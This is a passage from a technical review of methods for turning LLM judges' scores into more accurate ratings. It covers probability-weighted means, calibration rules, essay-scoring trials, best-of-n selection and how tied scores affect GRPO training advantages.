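| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
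| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary weighted mean. Any method that breaks ties also does better on this measure, because two answers with equal scores count as a contradiction if one of them wins the comparison. Breaking ties by coin toss would remove half of these contradictions. Accuracy improved less clearly. On the five-point scale, *TrustJudge* came closer than the printed score to the human-verified score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

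The formula printed in *TrustJudge* exponentiates the probabilities before rescaling them, which would compress the scores of anyone who used it as written. If the judge put all its probability on 5 out of 5, the result would be about 3.5. This may be a notation error, because the accompanying text refers to logits, the raw numbers behind the probabilities.

### Adding up the two orders

Averaging a judge's probabilities can also identify a preferred answer in some pairwise comparisons that the swap rule records as ties. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second. The swap rule records a tie, but the average for A is 62.5%, because the judge favoured A more strongly in one order than it favoured B in the other.

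Wang and colleagues found that combining the orders this way, before picking a verdict, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. The method cannot help much when position alone determines the verdict, as it often did for Yu and colleagues' judges.

*TrustJudge* similarly adds up the judge's probabilities across the two answer orders. For Llama-3.1-70B, this cut the share of five-answer groups with inconsistent verdicts from 15.2% to 4.4%. Many of the inconsistencies involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Breaking the ties removes these inconsistencies even if the new winners are wrong. The judge's agreement with the human-verified comparisons rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

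Probabilities can even make a ranking worse. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry models to small judges' comparisons of news summaries, using either the judges' probabilities or only the winners. Using only the winners often worked as well or better. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the average rank correlation with human scores was .36 with winners and .33 with probabilities. This is probably because the judges' probabilities are inconsistent with one another. If A beats B with probability .9 and B beats C with probability .9, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C with probability .99, but a judge may give a quite different probability.

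### The probability of "yes" and the model's internal activations

Girrbach and colleagues compared three alternatives to the printed score:

- the probability-weighted mean of the scores from 1 to 10;
- the probability of "yes" when the judge has to say whether the answer is good;
- a linear probe, which takes the judge's activations (its internal numbers just before it writes the score) and computes a weighted sum of them.

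The probe is trained on pairs of better and worse answers, so this method needs such pairs and access to the model's internals. The table shows average accuracy across ten sets of pairs, with ties between printed scores broken at random.

| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Weighted mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
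| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The weighted mean was best or joint best for three judges and failed for the other two. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, had near-zero results because it did not follow the new prompts and gave almost no usable scores. Its activations still contained useful information, and the probe was more accurate than its printed scores.

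When Girrbach and colleagues had Qwen3 14B rank answers from 22 models, its weighted means had a correlation of −.15 with GPT-5-mini's rankings, while its printed scores had a correlation of .40. They attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is the way Qwen models write numbers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to score coherence from 0 to 100 and found that the first token of the score was always a single digit, so software that read only this token would take an 85 for an 8. On a scale from 1 to 10, it would take a 10 for a 1.

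The probability of "yes" separated pairs fairly well, but most values were close to 0 or 1, so it was worse at showing how good an answer was. For Llama 3.3 70B, its average correlation with reference scores was .53, compared with .61 for the printed score. The probes were also worse at this, perhaps because they were trained only to separate good answers from bad. For Phi-4, their correlation was .46, compared with .59 for the printed scores. Probe results also varied considerably between training runs.

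Training the judge may make its probabilities more useful. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the judge to match the spread of scores that different people give the same answer.

### How written reasoning narrows the probabilities

Many evaluators ask a judge for an explanation before a score. Wang and colleagues found that this leaves less information in the probabilities. The table shows the average standard deviation of the judgment distribution, converted to points on the nine-point scale, and accuracy on RewardBench.

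| Judge | Reasoning first? | Standard deviation | Accuracy of the mode | Accuracy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.31 | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.82 | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 0.48 | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.81 | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Across the four judges, leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 points and that of the mode by 1.4. Nearly all of the gain came from the three small models.

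The narrower spread does not show that the judge has become more certain about the answer. Suppose 60% of a judge's possible explanations praise an answer's clarity and lead to a 5, while 40% point out an error and lead to a 2. Once the judge has written either explanation, almost all the probability falls on the matching score. A weighted mean calculated at that point is close to 5 or 2, although the average over all explanations is 3.8.

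Reasoning still helped small judges that chose the better of two answers. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Comparing two answers in one step seems too hard for these models. GPT-4o did better without reasoning on RewardBench (90.5% versus 88.6%) and slightly worse on MT-Bench.

These results come from models from 2024 or earlier that gave brief explanations, with one reasoning prompt for each setting, so they may not apply to models trained to reason at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking judges and found that the thinking judges performed better. In *TrustJudge*, the printed scores of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, contradicted its comparisons in 58.8% of pairs, and the weighted mean reduced this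 only to 53.6%.

### Running the judge several times

Many commercial services do not return token probabilities, and others return only some of them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a five-point scale but not for all 101 scores from 0 to 100.

The usual substitute is to run the judge several times at a temperature above zero and average the printed scores. Gondara and colleagues point out that either method would make even a yes-or-no format effectively continuous. Sampling uses the same variation between runs that makes a single score unreliable. When Girrbach and colleagues scored each answer ten times, even the steadiest judges matched their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

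Sampling takes many more runs than reading the probabilities, which takes one run per answer. For answers A and B, whose means are 0.55 points apart, ten runs each would still give the wrong order about 9% of the time and a tie about 4% of the time. Forty runs each would reduce the chance of a wrong order to about 0.5%. Sampling also recovers no information if the probabilities have collapsed, as may have happened in Sato and colleagues' tuned models.

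For reasoning judges, however, averaging over sampled runs can capture disagreement between explanations that the final probabilities miss, because each run produces a new explanation. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how to combine such runs in pairwise comparisons with a tie option, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B as judges.

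The simplest method, a majority vote, treats a 5–4 split the same as a 9–0 split. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead calculate a margin from the numbers of votes for A and B:

margin = ½ ln[(votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)]

This gives 0.09 for 5–4 and 1.15 for 9–0. A version of Davidson's tie model then turns the margin and the share of tie votes into probabilities for A, B and a tie. Its three parameters come from a small set of pairs, usually 50 to 100, with known verdicts. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on three tasks.

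| Task | Majority, 4 runs | Majority, 12 runs | Vote-count model, 4 runs | Vote-count model, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

Tripling the number of runs made the majority vote less accurate on two of the three tasks. More votes give a better estimate of the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict can be wrong, for example because the judge declares too few ties. The vote-count model improved on all three tasks, although part of its advantage comes from the known verdicts, not the extra runs. With two runs on the translation task, it agreed with the human consensus better than four of the eight raters did, and with 12 runs, better than seven did. On most tasks, using more than about 12 runs helped little.

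Averaging cannot remove an error that recurs in every run, such as the preference for a 2 that Fujinuma found in Qwen2.5 models. Using several different judges helps if their errors differ. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ (rho), the average of m judges has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

The six judges in *JudgeMoE* had an average error correlation of .78, so a simple average of their scores would still have about 81% of a single judge's error variance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a much lower correlation of .21 in a panel of ten judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate frontier judges, the correlation was .56, even though they came from different companies. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.8 independent judges.

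## Calibration and matching of score distributions

Averaging does not remove errors that every run or judge shares, such as constant harshness, but calibration can. It uses anchors, which are sample answers that people have scored, to find a rule that converts the judge's scores into more accurate ones without changing the judge.

### Calibration rules worked on ten answers

Suppose a judge and a careful human both score ten answers from 1 to 10:

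| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Human | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The judge's average is 7 and the human's is 6. The standard deviations are 0.89 and 1.34, and the correlation is .58.

The simplest rule is a mean offset, which subtracts the one-point difference between the averages from every judge score.

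Linear equating matches the standard deviation as well. It multiplies each score's distance from the judge's average by 1.34 / 0.89 ≈ 1.5 and adds the result to the human average, which gives 6 + 1.5(score − 7).

Equipercentile matching, also known as quantile matching, replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. The new score is F_H⁻¹(F_J(score)), where F_J gives the share of judge scores at or below a value and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score at that share. Here 70% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower. The human's scores in ascending order are 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8. The seventh is 6, so a judge score of 7 becomes 6. An 8 stays an 8, and a 5 or a 6 becomes a 4.

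Isotonic regression starts from the average human score for each judge score. For judge scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, suppose these averages are 5, 4, 6 and 7. The first two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their pooled average, 4.5. The fitted scores have the lowest squared error on the anchors among all rules that never assign a lower score to a higher judge score.

The table also includes an ordinary least-squares line, 6 + 0.875(score − 7).

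| Rule | 5 becomes | 6 becomes | 7 becomes | 8 becomes | Standard deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| Mean offset | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| Linear equating | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| Quantile matching | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Least-squares line | 4.25 | 5.13 | 6 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

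The two rules that widen the spread have larger errors than the plain offset. They also don't depend on which human score belongs to which answer, so shuffling the human's scores would not change them. Under these rules, even a judge that scored at random could therefore have a histogram that resembles the human's.

These errors are measured on the same ten answers used to fit the rules, which favours flexible methods such as isotonic regression. A fair comparison needs human-scored answers that were not used in the fitting.

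### Ties and wrong orders remain

All these rules take the judge's score as their only input, so answers with the same score stay tied. The five answers that the judge scored 7 all become 6, although the human scores for them range from 4 to 8. The rules also cannot reverse the order of two scores, so they cannot correct a pair that the judge ranked in the wrong order. In this example, quantile matching and isotonic regression also add a tie between answers A and B.

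Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods on five data sets, with judges that included GPT-5 and Kimi K3. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration. After calibration, the average error of a smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, came within 0.023 points of GPT-5's, mostly because it used the scale better, not because it was better at telling answers apart.

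### Adding the judge's explanation

To break ties or reverse an order, a rule needs more information than the score. Suppose the judge's written comments mention a factual error in answers B, C and H. A regression on both the score and this fact gives

6.57 + 0.875(score − 7) − 1.90 if the comment mentions an error

Answers C and G both had a 7, but C now gets 4.7 and G gets 6.6. Answer H drops from 8 to 5.5, below the error-free answers that had a 7. The human's scores support all of these changes, though three fitted numbers are a lot for ten answers.

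Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, convert the judge's whole explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then fit a regularized regression on the embedding and the judge's score. The table shows results for two small judges on summaries scored from 1 to 7 and on chatbot replies from HelpSteer2. They trained on about 860 human-scored summaries and 2,030 replies.

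| Judge and task | Squared error before | After | Rank correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B, summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | .315 | .292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | .212 | .176 |
| Prometheus 7B, replies | 2.23 | 1.43 | .152 | .244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replies | 2.19 | 1.37 | .186 | .243 |

The study's figures imply that giving every summary the average human score would have had an error of about 2.9, so nearly all of the drop in error from 6.35 to 2.63 came from correcting the level and spread of the scores. The rankings of the summaries got slightly worse, but on the replies, the explanations helped to rank the answers.

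The extra input can be much simpler than an embedding. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that adding an answer's length improved the ranking, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses measurable features to model the gap between LLM and human judgments.

### What restoring the spread costs

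A compressed set of scores may look as though it needs stretching, but stretching it can make it less accurate. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the judge's scores have a correlation of r with it, and calibration gives them the right average and a standard deviation of s. The average squared error is the variance of the scores plus the variance of quality, minus twice their covariance:

s² + 1 − 2rs

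The error is lowest when s equals r, the ideal shrinkage derived earlier. With a correlation of .6, the error is then .36 + 1 − .72 = .64. Restoring the full spread, with s = 1, raises it to 1 + 1 − 1.2 = .80.

At a correlation of r, restoring the spread raises the error from 1 − r² to 2(1 − r), a factor of 2 / (1 + r). The increase is 25% at a correlation of .6 but only 5% at .9. If the correlation is below .5, the error after restoring the spread is above 1, so giving every answer the average score would be more accurate.

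### When the full spread is worth the cost

Squared error is the right measure for someone who wants the best estimate for each answer. Other uses need a wider spread. Suppose an answer passes if its quality is at least one standard deviation above average, which is true of 15.9% of answers when quality follows a normal curve. For the same judge, with a correlation of .6:

| Scores | Answers that pass | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
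|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken (s = .6) | 4.8% | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Full spread (s = 1) | 15.9% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Judging answers by the shrunken scores misclassifies about 15% of them, compared with 17% for scores with the full spread. But the share of answers that pass on the shrunken scores is less than a third of the share that is good enough. With the full spread, the right share passes, even though more than half of the answers that pass are not good enough.

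Comparing the average quality of two groups requires an even wider spread. The table shows groups whose true averages differ by one point, assuming the judge makes the same kinds of error on both.

| Standard deviation of the scores | What it gets right | Average squared error | Difference shown between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Individual answers, as far as possible | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | The overall distribution | 0.80 | 0.60 |
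| 1.67 | The difference between the groups | 1.78 | 1.00 |

When two groups of answers are compared, shrinkage pulls the scores of both towards the overall average and hides most of the difference between them. Restoring the spread of the scores recovers only part of that difference, because some of the restored spread is noise. To show the full difference, the scores must rise by one point for each point of true quality, and the noise then makes them more spread out than true quality. Each score is then a poor estimate of that answer's quality, but most of the noise cancels out when each group has many answers.

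### A trial with 100 essays

Sunkavalli tested three of these rules on the Brazilian ENEM essays from the twelve-judge audit, which are scored from 0 to 1000. Sunkavalli fitted each rule on 100 human-scored essays and measured the error on 400 others, repeating this with 200 random splits. The second column below shows the root-mean-square error, averaged across the judges. The last two columns show the share of all essays that Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, put on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

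| Rule | Error, all judges | Wrongly failed by Nova Lite | Wrongly passed by Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from the offset, and the difference between it and the linear rule was too small to be conclusive. Equipercentile matching was much less accurate. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but the error added by restoring the spread is enough to explain it. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them was .515. The formula for the full spread therefore predicts an error of 180 × √(2 × .485) = 177 without any overfitting. Giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180, so the matched scores were hardly better.

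The same arithmetic suggests that the trial's "linear equating" was actually a least-squares line. Matching the standard deviation would also have given an error of about 177, while a least-squares line should give 180 × √(1 − .515²) = 154, the figure in the table. The audit's variance estimates imply that a typical judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 137 points. This is less than the human scores' 180 but more than the 93 that would minimize squared error, so the most accurate line compresses the judge's scores further.

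With equipercentile matching, Nova Lite wrongly failed as many essays as it wrongly passed, so its overall pass rate matched the human one. With the other two rules, it passed too many essays.

No rule made the individual decisions reliable. Even after the offset or linear correction, 26% of the essays were on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make such decisions unaided.

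### Why another comparison favoured quantile matching

Subasic and colleagues judged quantile matching more favourably. Their version, which updates the rule as each new human score arrives, ranked first overall among the 17 methods. The table shows median results on five-point scales for answers not used in the fitting. The distance between histograms is the average number of points that scores would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. The first row is calculated from the improvements that the study reports.

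| Rule | Average absolute error | Distance from the human histogram | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Isotonic regression matched the human histogram less well than the raw scores did, because it replaces each judge score with an average, and averages rarely reach the extremes. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) also found that isotonic regression compressed its judges' scores. The paper attributes this to the scale's ceiling, because the judges had been too strict and the correction pushed their scores up towards the maximum of 5. Averaging probably contributed too.

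Quantile matching may have done better here than in the essay trial because Subasic and colleagues measured absolute error. It gives whole-point scores that often equal a common human score. This helps more with absolute error and exact matches than with squared error, which is lowest when the prediction is the mean.

No single number is enough to identify the best rule. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommends separately reporting the error in the overall average, the error on individual answers, and the match between the score distributions. A rule that gives every answer the human average has no error in the overall average, but it can't distinguish one answer from another or reproduce the spread of human scores.

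### How many anchors a rule needs

Simple calibration rules need few anchors. In the essay trial, the offset's error fell from 167 with 10 essays to 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Subasic and colleagues found that methods fitted in a single step improved by only 4.3% with ten times as many human scores.

Flexible calibration rules can make use of more anchors than simple ones. Morandi compared a straight line with a small neural network on an artificial judge with a curved bias, using GPT-4's scores as the reference. With 100 anchors, their errors on individual answers were about the same. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.320 points and the line's was 0.359, because a straight line cannot fit a curved bias however many anchors it has.

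Calibration works poorly on some data sets, however many anchors there are. No method that Subasic and colleagues tested worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric. The same judge score can mean different things under different rubrics, so a single rule cannot correct the scores for all of them.

### Targets from another population

Calibration assumes that the anchors resemble the answers it will be applied to. When they do not, matching distributions can erase real differences.

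*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a borrowed target. It uses a model to predict how satisfied a user was with each reply in a conversation, then matches the predictions to the scores the same user gave in other kinds of conversation. This accounts for personal habits, such as rarely giving a 5, and needs no human scores from the new setting. But suppose a user's earlier scores were 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the next conversation goes so badly that the model scores all five replies between 1 and 2. Matching turns those scores into 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so the best of five bad replies gets a 5.

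Matching each chatbot's scores separately to the same target distribution gives all the chatbots the same average, even if some are better than others. Fitting one rule to a mixture of all the chatbots' answers avoids this. Applying a forced distribution separately to two unequal teams causes the same problem.

Changing the rubric can also make a rule out of date. When Sunkavalli's judges gave each ENEM essay a single overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge. A new version of a model has a similar effect. On average, calibrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, each on 100 essays, removed the 133-point gap between their scores, although a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points either way.

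An easy precaution is to keep a fixed set of essays and have both versions score them. A set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### Asking for the distribution in the prompt

Someone running an evaluation could instead tell the judge what share of answers should get each score. Rilke and Sliwka came close to this when they defined GPT-5-mini's five grades as fifths of the group. This worked for job applications in groups of five but not for chief executives.

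When each prompt contains only one answer, the judge can only meet a quota for each score by guessing where that answer would rank among the others. Putting several answers in one prompt lets the judge meet the quota, but the quota then applies to each small group regardless of its quality. Collecting all the scores first and then matching them to a target distribution avoids applying the quota group by group, but it cannot separate answers that the judge scored the same. A prompt that makes the judge compare those answers might separate them.

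### Removing a number habit

The methods so far correct the final score. If a judge simply tends to write certain digits, the person running the evaluation can try to correct the judge's digit probabilities before it outputs a score. This can break ties.

Contextual calibration measures a judge's bias toward particular scores by replacing the text to be judged with something empty, such as "N/A". If the judge still gives a 4 a high probability, the method attributes this to bias and lowers the probability of a 4 for real answers. However, "N/A" is itself a bad answer, so a judge that gives it the lowest score may be correct. The method would then wrongly make low scores less likely for real answers.

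Sato and colleagues tried distribution calibration, which compares how often the judge gives each score with how often people do. They sampled ten scores for each item and took a weighted average, giving a score of y the weight

target frequency of y / judge's frequency of y

The judge's frequencies were estimated from 1,000 samples, and the target frequencies from a smooth curve fitted to human scores. Suppose 70% of a judge's scores are 8s and 10% are 6s, while people give each of these scores 20% of the time. Dividing the human frequency by the judge's gives an 8 a weight of 0.29 and a 6 a weight of 2. If an item's ten samples are nine 8s and one 6, weighting lowers its average from 7.8 to 7.1. But an item with ten 8s stays at 8 under any weights, so the method can do little once a judge's probabilities have collapsed onto one score.

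The scores became less clustered in six of eight tests, but their correlation with human scores rose in only four and fell in four. In one test, Llama 3's scores for grammar corrections became less clustered, with kurtosis falling from 3.5 to 1.0, but their correlation with human scores fell from .18 to .02.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (August 2026) propose a third approach in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*. They ask the judge for a random number on the scoring scale and record the probability of each digit. A model with no number habit would make all the digits equally likely. For each score y, they add

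λ × [log(uniform probability) − log(probability of y as a random number)]

to the judge's logit. They choose λ, which sets the strength of the correction, on a sample with human scores. With λ = 1, a digit that the model picks three times as often as the others loses two-thirds of its weight relative to them.

They tested this on five open models from 2024, with and without the grading instructions in the random-number prompt. The table shows average rank correlations with human scores.

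| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers, with grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | .130 | .156 | .127 | .144 | .138 |
| Coherence of summaries | .344 | .368 | .322 | .350 | .380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | .619 | .681 | .610 | .650 | .715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | .563 | .628 | .558 | .581 | .617 |

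Using random numbers with the grading instructions worked best on two tasks, and contextual calibration worked best on the other two. Distribution calibration was slightly worse than no correction on all four. The averages depend heavily on one model. On sentence similarity, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation rose from .07 to .47 with the random-number method. The other models' average rose only from .75 to .78.

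The method did little for the judges' ratings of the helpfulness of chatbot replies from HelpSteer2. On a scale from 0 to 4, four of the five judges gave most replies a 3, although the most common human score was 4. But the models rarely chose 3 when they picked random numbers, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. Suppose a judge gives a score of 3 a probability of .60, and when picking random numbers chooses 3 10% of the time and each of the other four digits 22.5% of the time. The full correction raises the probability of a 3 to .77.

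Asato and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability. A general bias toward the digit 3 cannot explain why these judges gave it so often. They may have chosen the second-best grade for its meaning, as GPT-4o seemed to do when letters replaced the digits.

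## Effects on answer selection and training rewards

Calibration cannot separate answers that have the same score, and some uses of a judge depend on separating them. The simplest is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If several answers share the top score, the system must pick one at random. Training on a judge's scores has the same problem and a second one, because the gaps between scores also affect how the model changes.

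Judges tend to score generously, so answers are likely to tie for the top score. Girrbach and colleagues found that two of their judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected.

### Picking the best of four answers

Eddie Landesberg measured how much this harms answer selection in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026). The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, all from Llama models of similar quality. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its picks with the reference scores that came with the data.

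The main measure is the share of the possible gain over random picking that the judge achieves. Random picking scores 0% and always picking the best answer scores 100%. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74, so a judge can add at most 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same score adds nothing. One that ties the first two above the others averages 0.80, achieving 37% of the possible gain.

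GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Yet its scores had an overall correlation of .47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only .27.

A small invented example shows how the two correlations can differ:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
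|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, reference | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Easy prompt, judge | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hard prompt, reference | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard prompt, judge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Across all eight answers, the judge's scores have a .97 correlation with the reference scores because they reflect which prompt got better answers. But they don't distinguish between answers to the same prompt, so the judge's picks are random. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's scores.

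Ties further weakened the already weak signal within prompts. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores. In a subset of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score in 99% of cases.

Including easy comparisons in a test can hide these problems. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to .82 and the captured gain rose to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four good answers.

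Landesberg also ran five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 did far better than the other four judges, so a newer judge may lose much less. But all five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. The four answers came from more than one model or set of instructions, whereas developers often draw all the candidates from a single model, which may make them harder to tell apart. In a pilot that used a single model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, the overall correlation was .70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot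 had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

### Ways to break the ties

In one test, GPT-5 chose between answers much better when it compared them directly. Of 7,000 pairs, it rated 59.8% as ties when it scored each answer separately and 3.9% when it saw both together. Its share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both figures, and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing between four.

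The benefit disappeared in a stricter test where the judge compared every pair among four answers. The table shows the share of the possible gain achieved in each of Landesberg's tests.

| Test | Judge | Separate scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some comparisons missing, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, all six comparisons, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
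| Best of four, all six comparisons, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the last two rows, the comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the separate scores. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its result on the larger sets that the numbers in that row can be given little weight. Still, two judges did worse with comparisons, so switching to them may not help. Landesberg recommends testing a judge on the same kind of choice it will have to make.

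Another approach is to score each answer several times. Averaging five GPT-5 scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points, so most of the answers chosen by breaking ties were apparently little better than random picks. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when they were close, achieved most of the accuracy gain with 7.7 judgments per prompt instead of 20.

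Calibration helped even less, as expected, because it keeps the order of scores. Isotonic regression raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but slightly lowered their share of the possible gain. Adding answer length to the rule broke ties and raised that share by 2.6 points, but the judges then ranked fewer pairs correctly.

### How GRPO turns scores into training signals

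Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a judge or another scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight or sixteen, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

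Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. The formula compares answers to the same prompt, so a judge that can only tell easy prompts from hard ones doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help in best-of-n selection.

Suppose the judge gives all eight answers a 7. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from this prompt, even if the answers differ greatly in quality.

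Suppose the judge gives seven answers a 7 and one an 8. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer scored 8 has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = 2.65. The table compares this group with three others.

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the best answer | Advantage of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 7s | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 7s and an 8 | 7.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
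| Seven 2s and a 10 | 3 | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6.5 | 2.29 | 1.53 | −1.53 |

If one answer scores higher than seven tied ones, its advantage is √7 (about 2.65), or 2.47 if the software uses the sample standard deviation, whether it leads by one point or eight. The lone 8 also gets a larger advantage than the 10 in the last row, where the judge used most of the scale.

The extra point may be due to chance. Suppose all eight answers are equally good, and each has a 95% chance of getting a 7 from the judge and a 5% chance of getting an 8. About 66% of such groups get eight equal scores and provide no training signal. Another 28% contain exactly one 8, and the answer that received it gets an advantage of 2.65 by luck.

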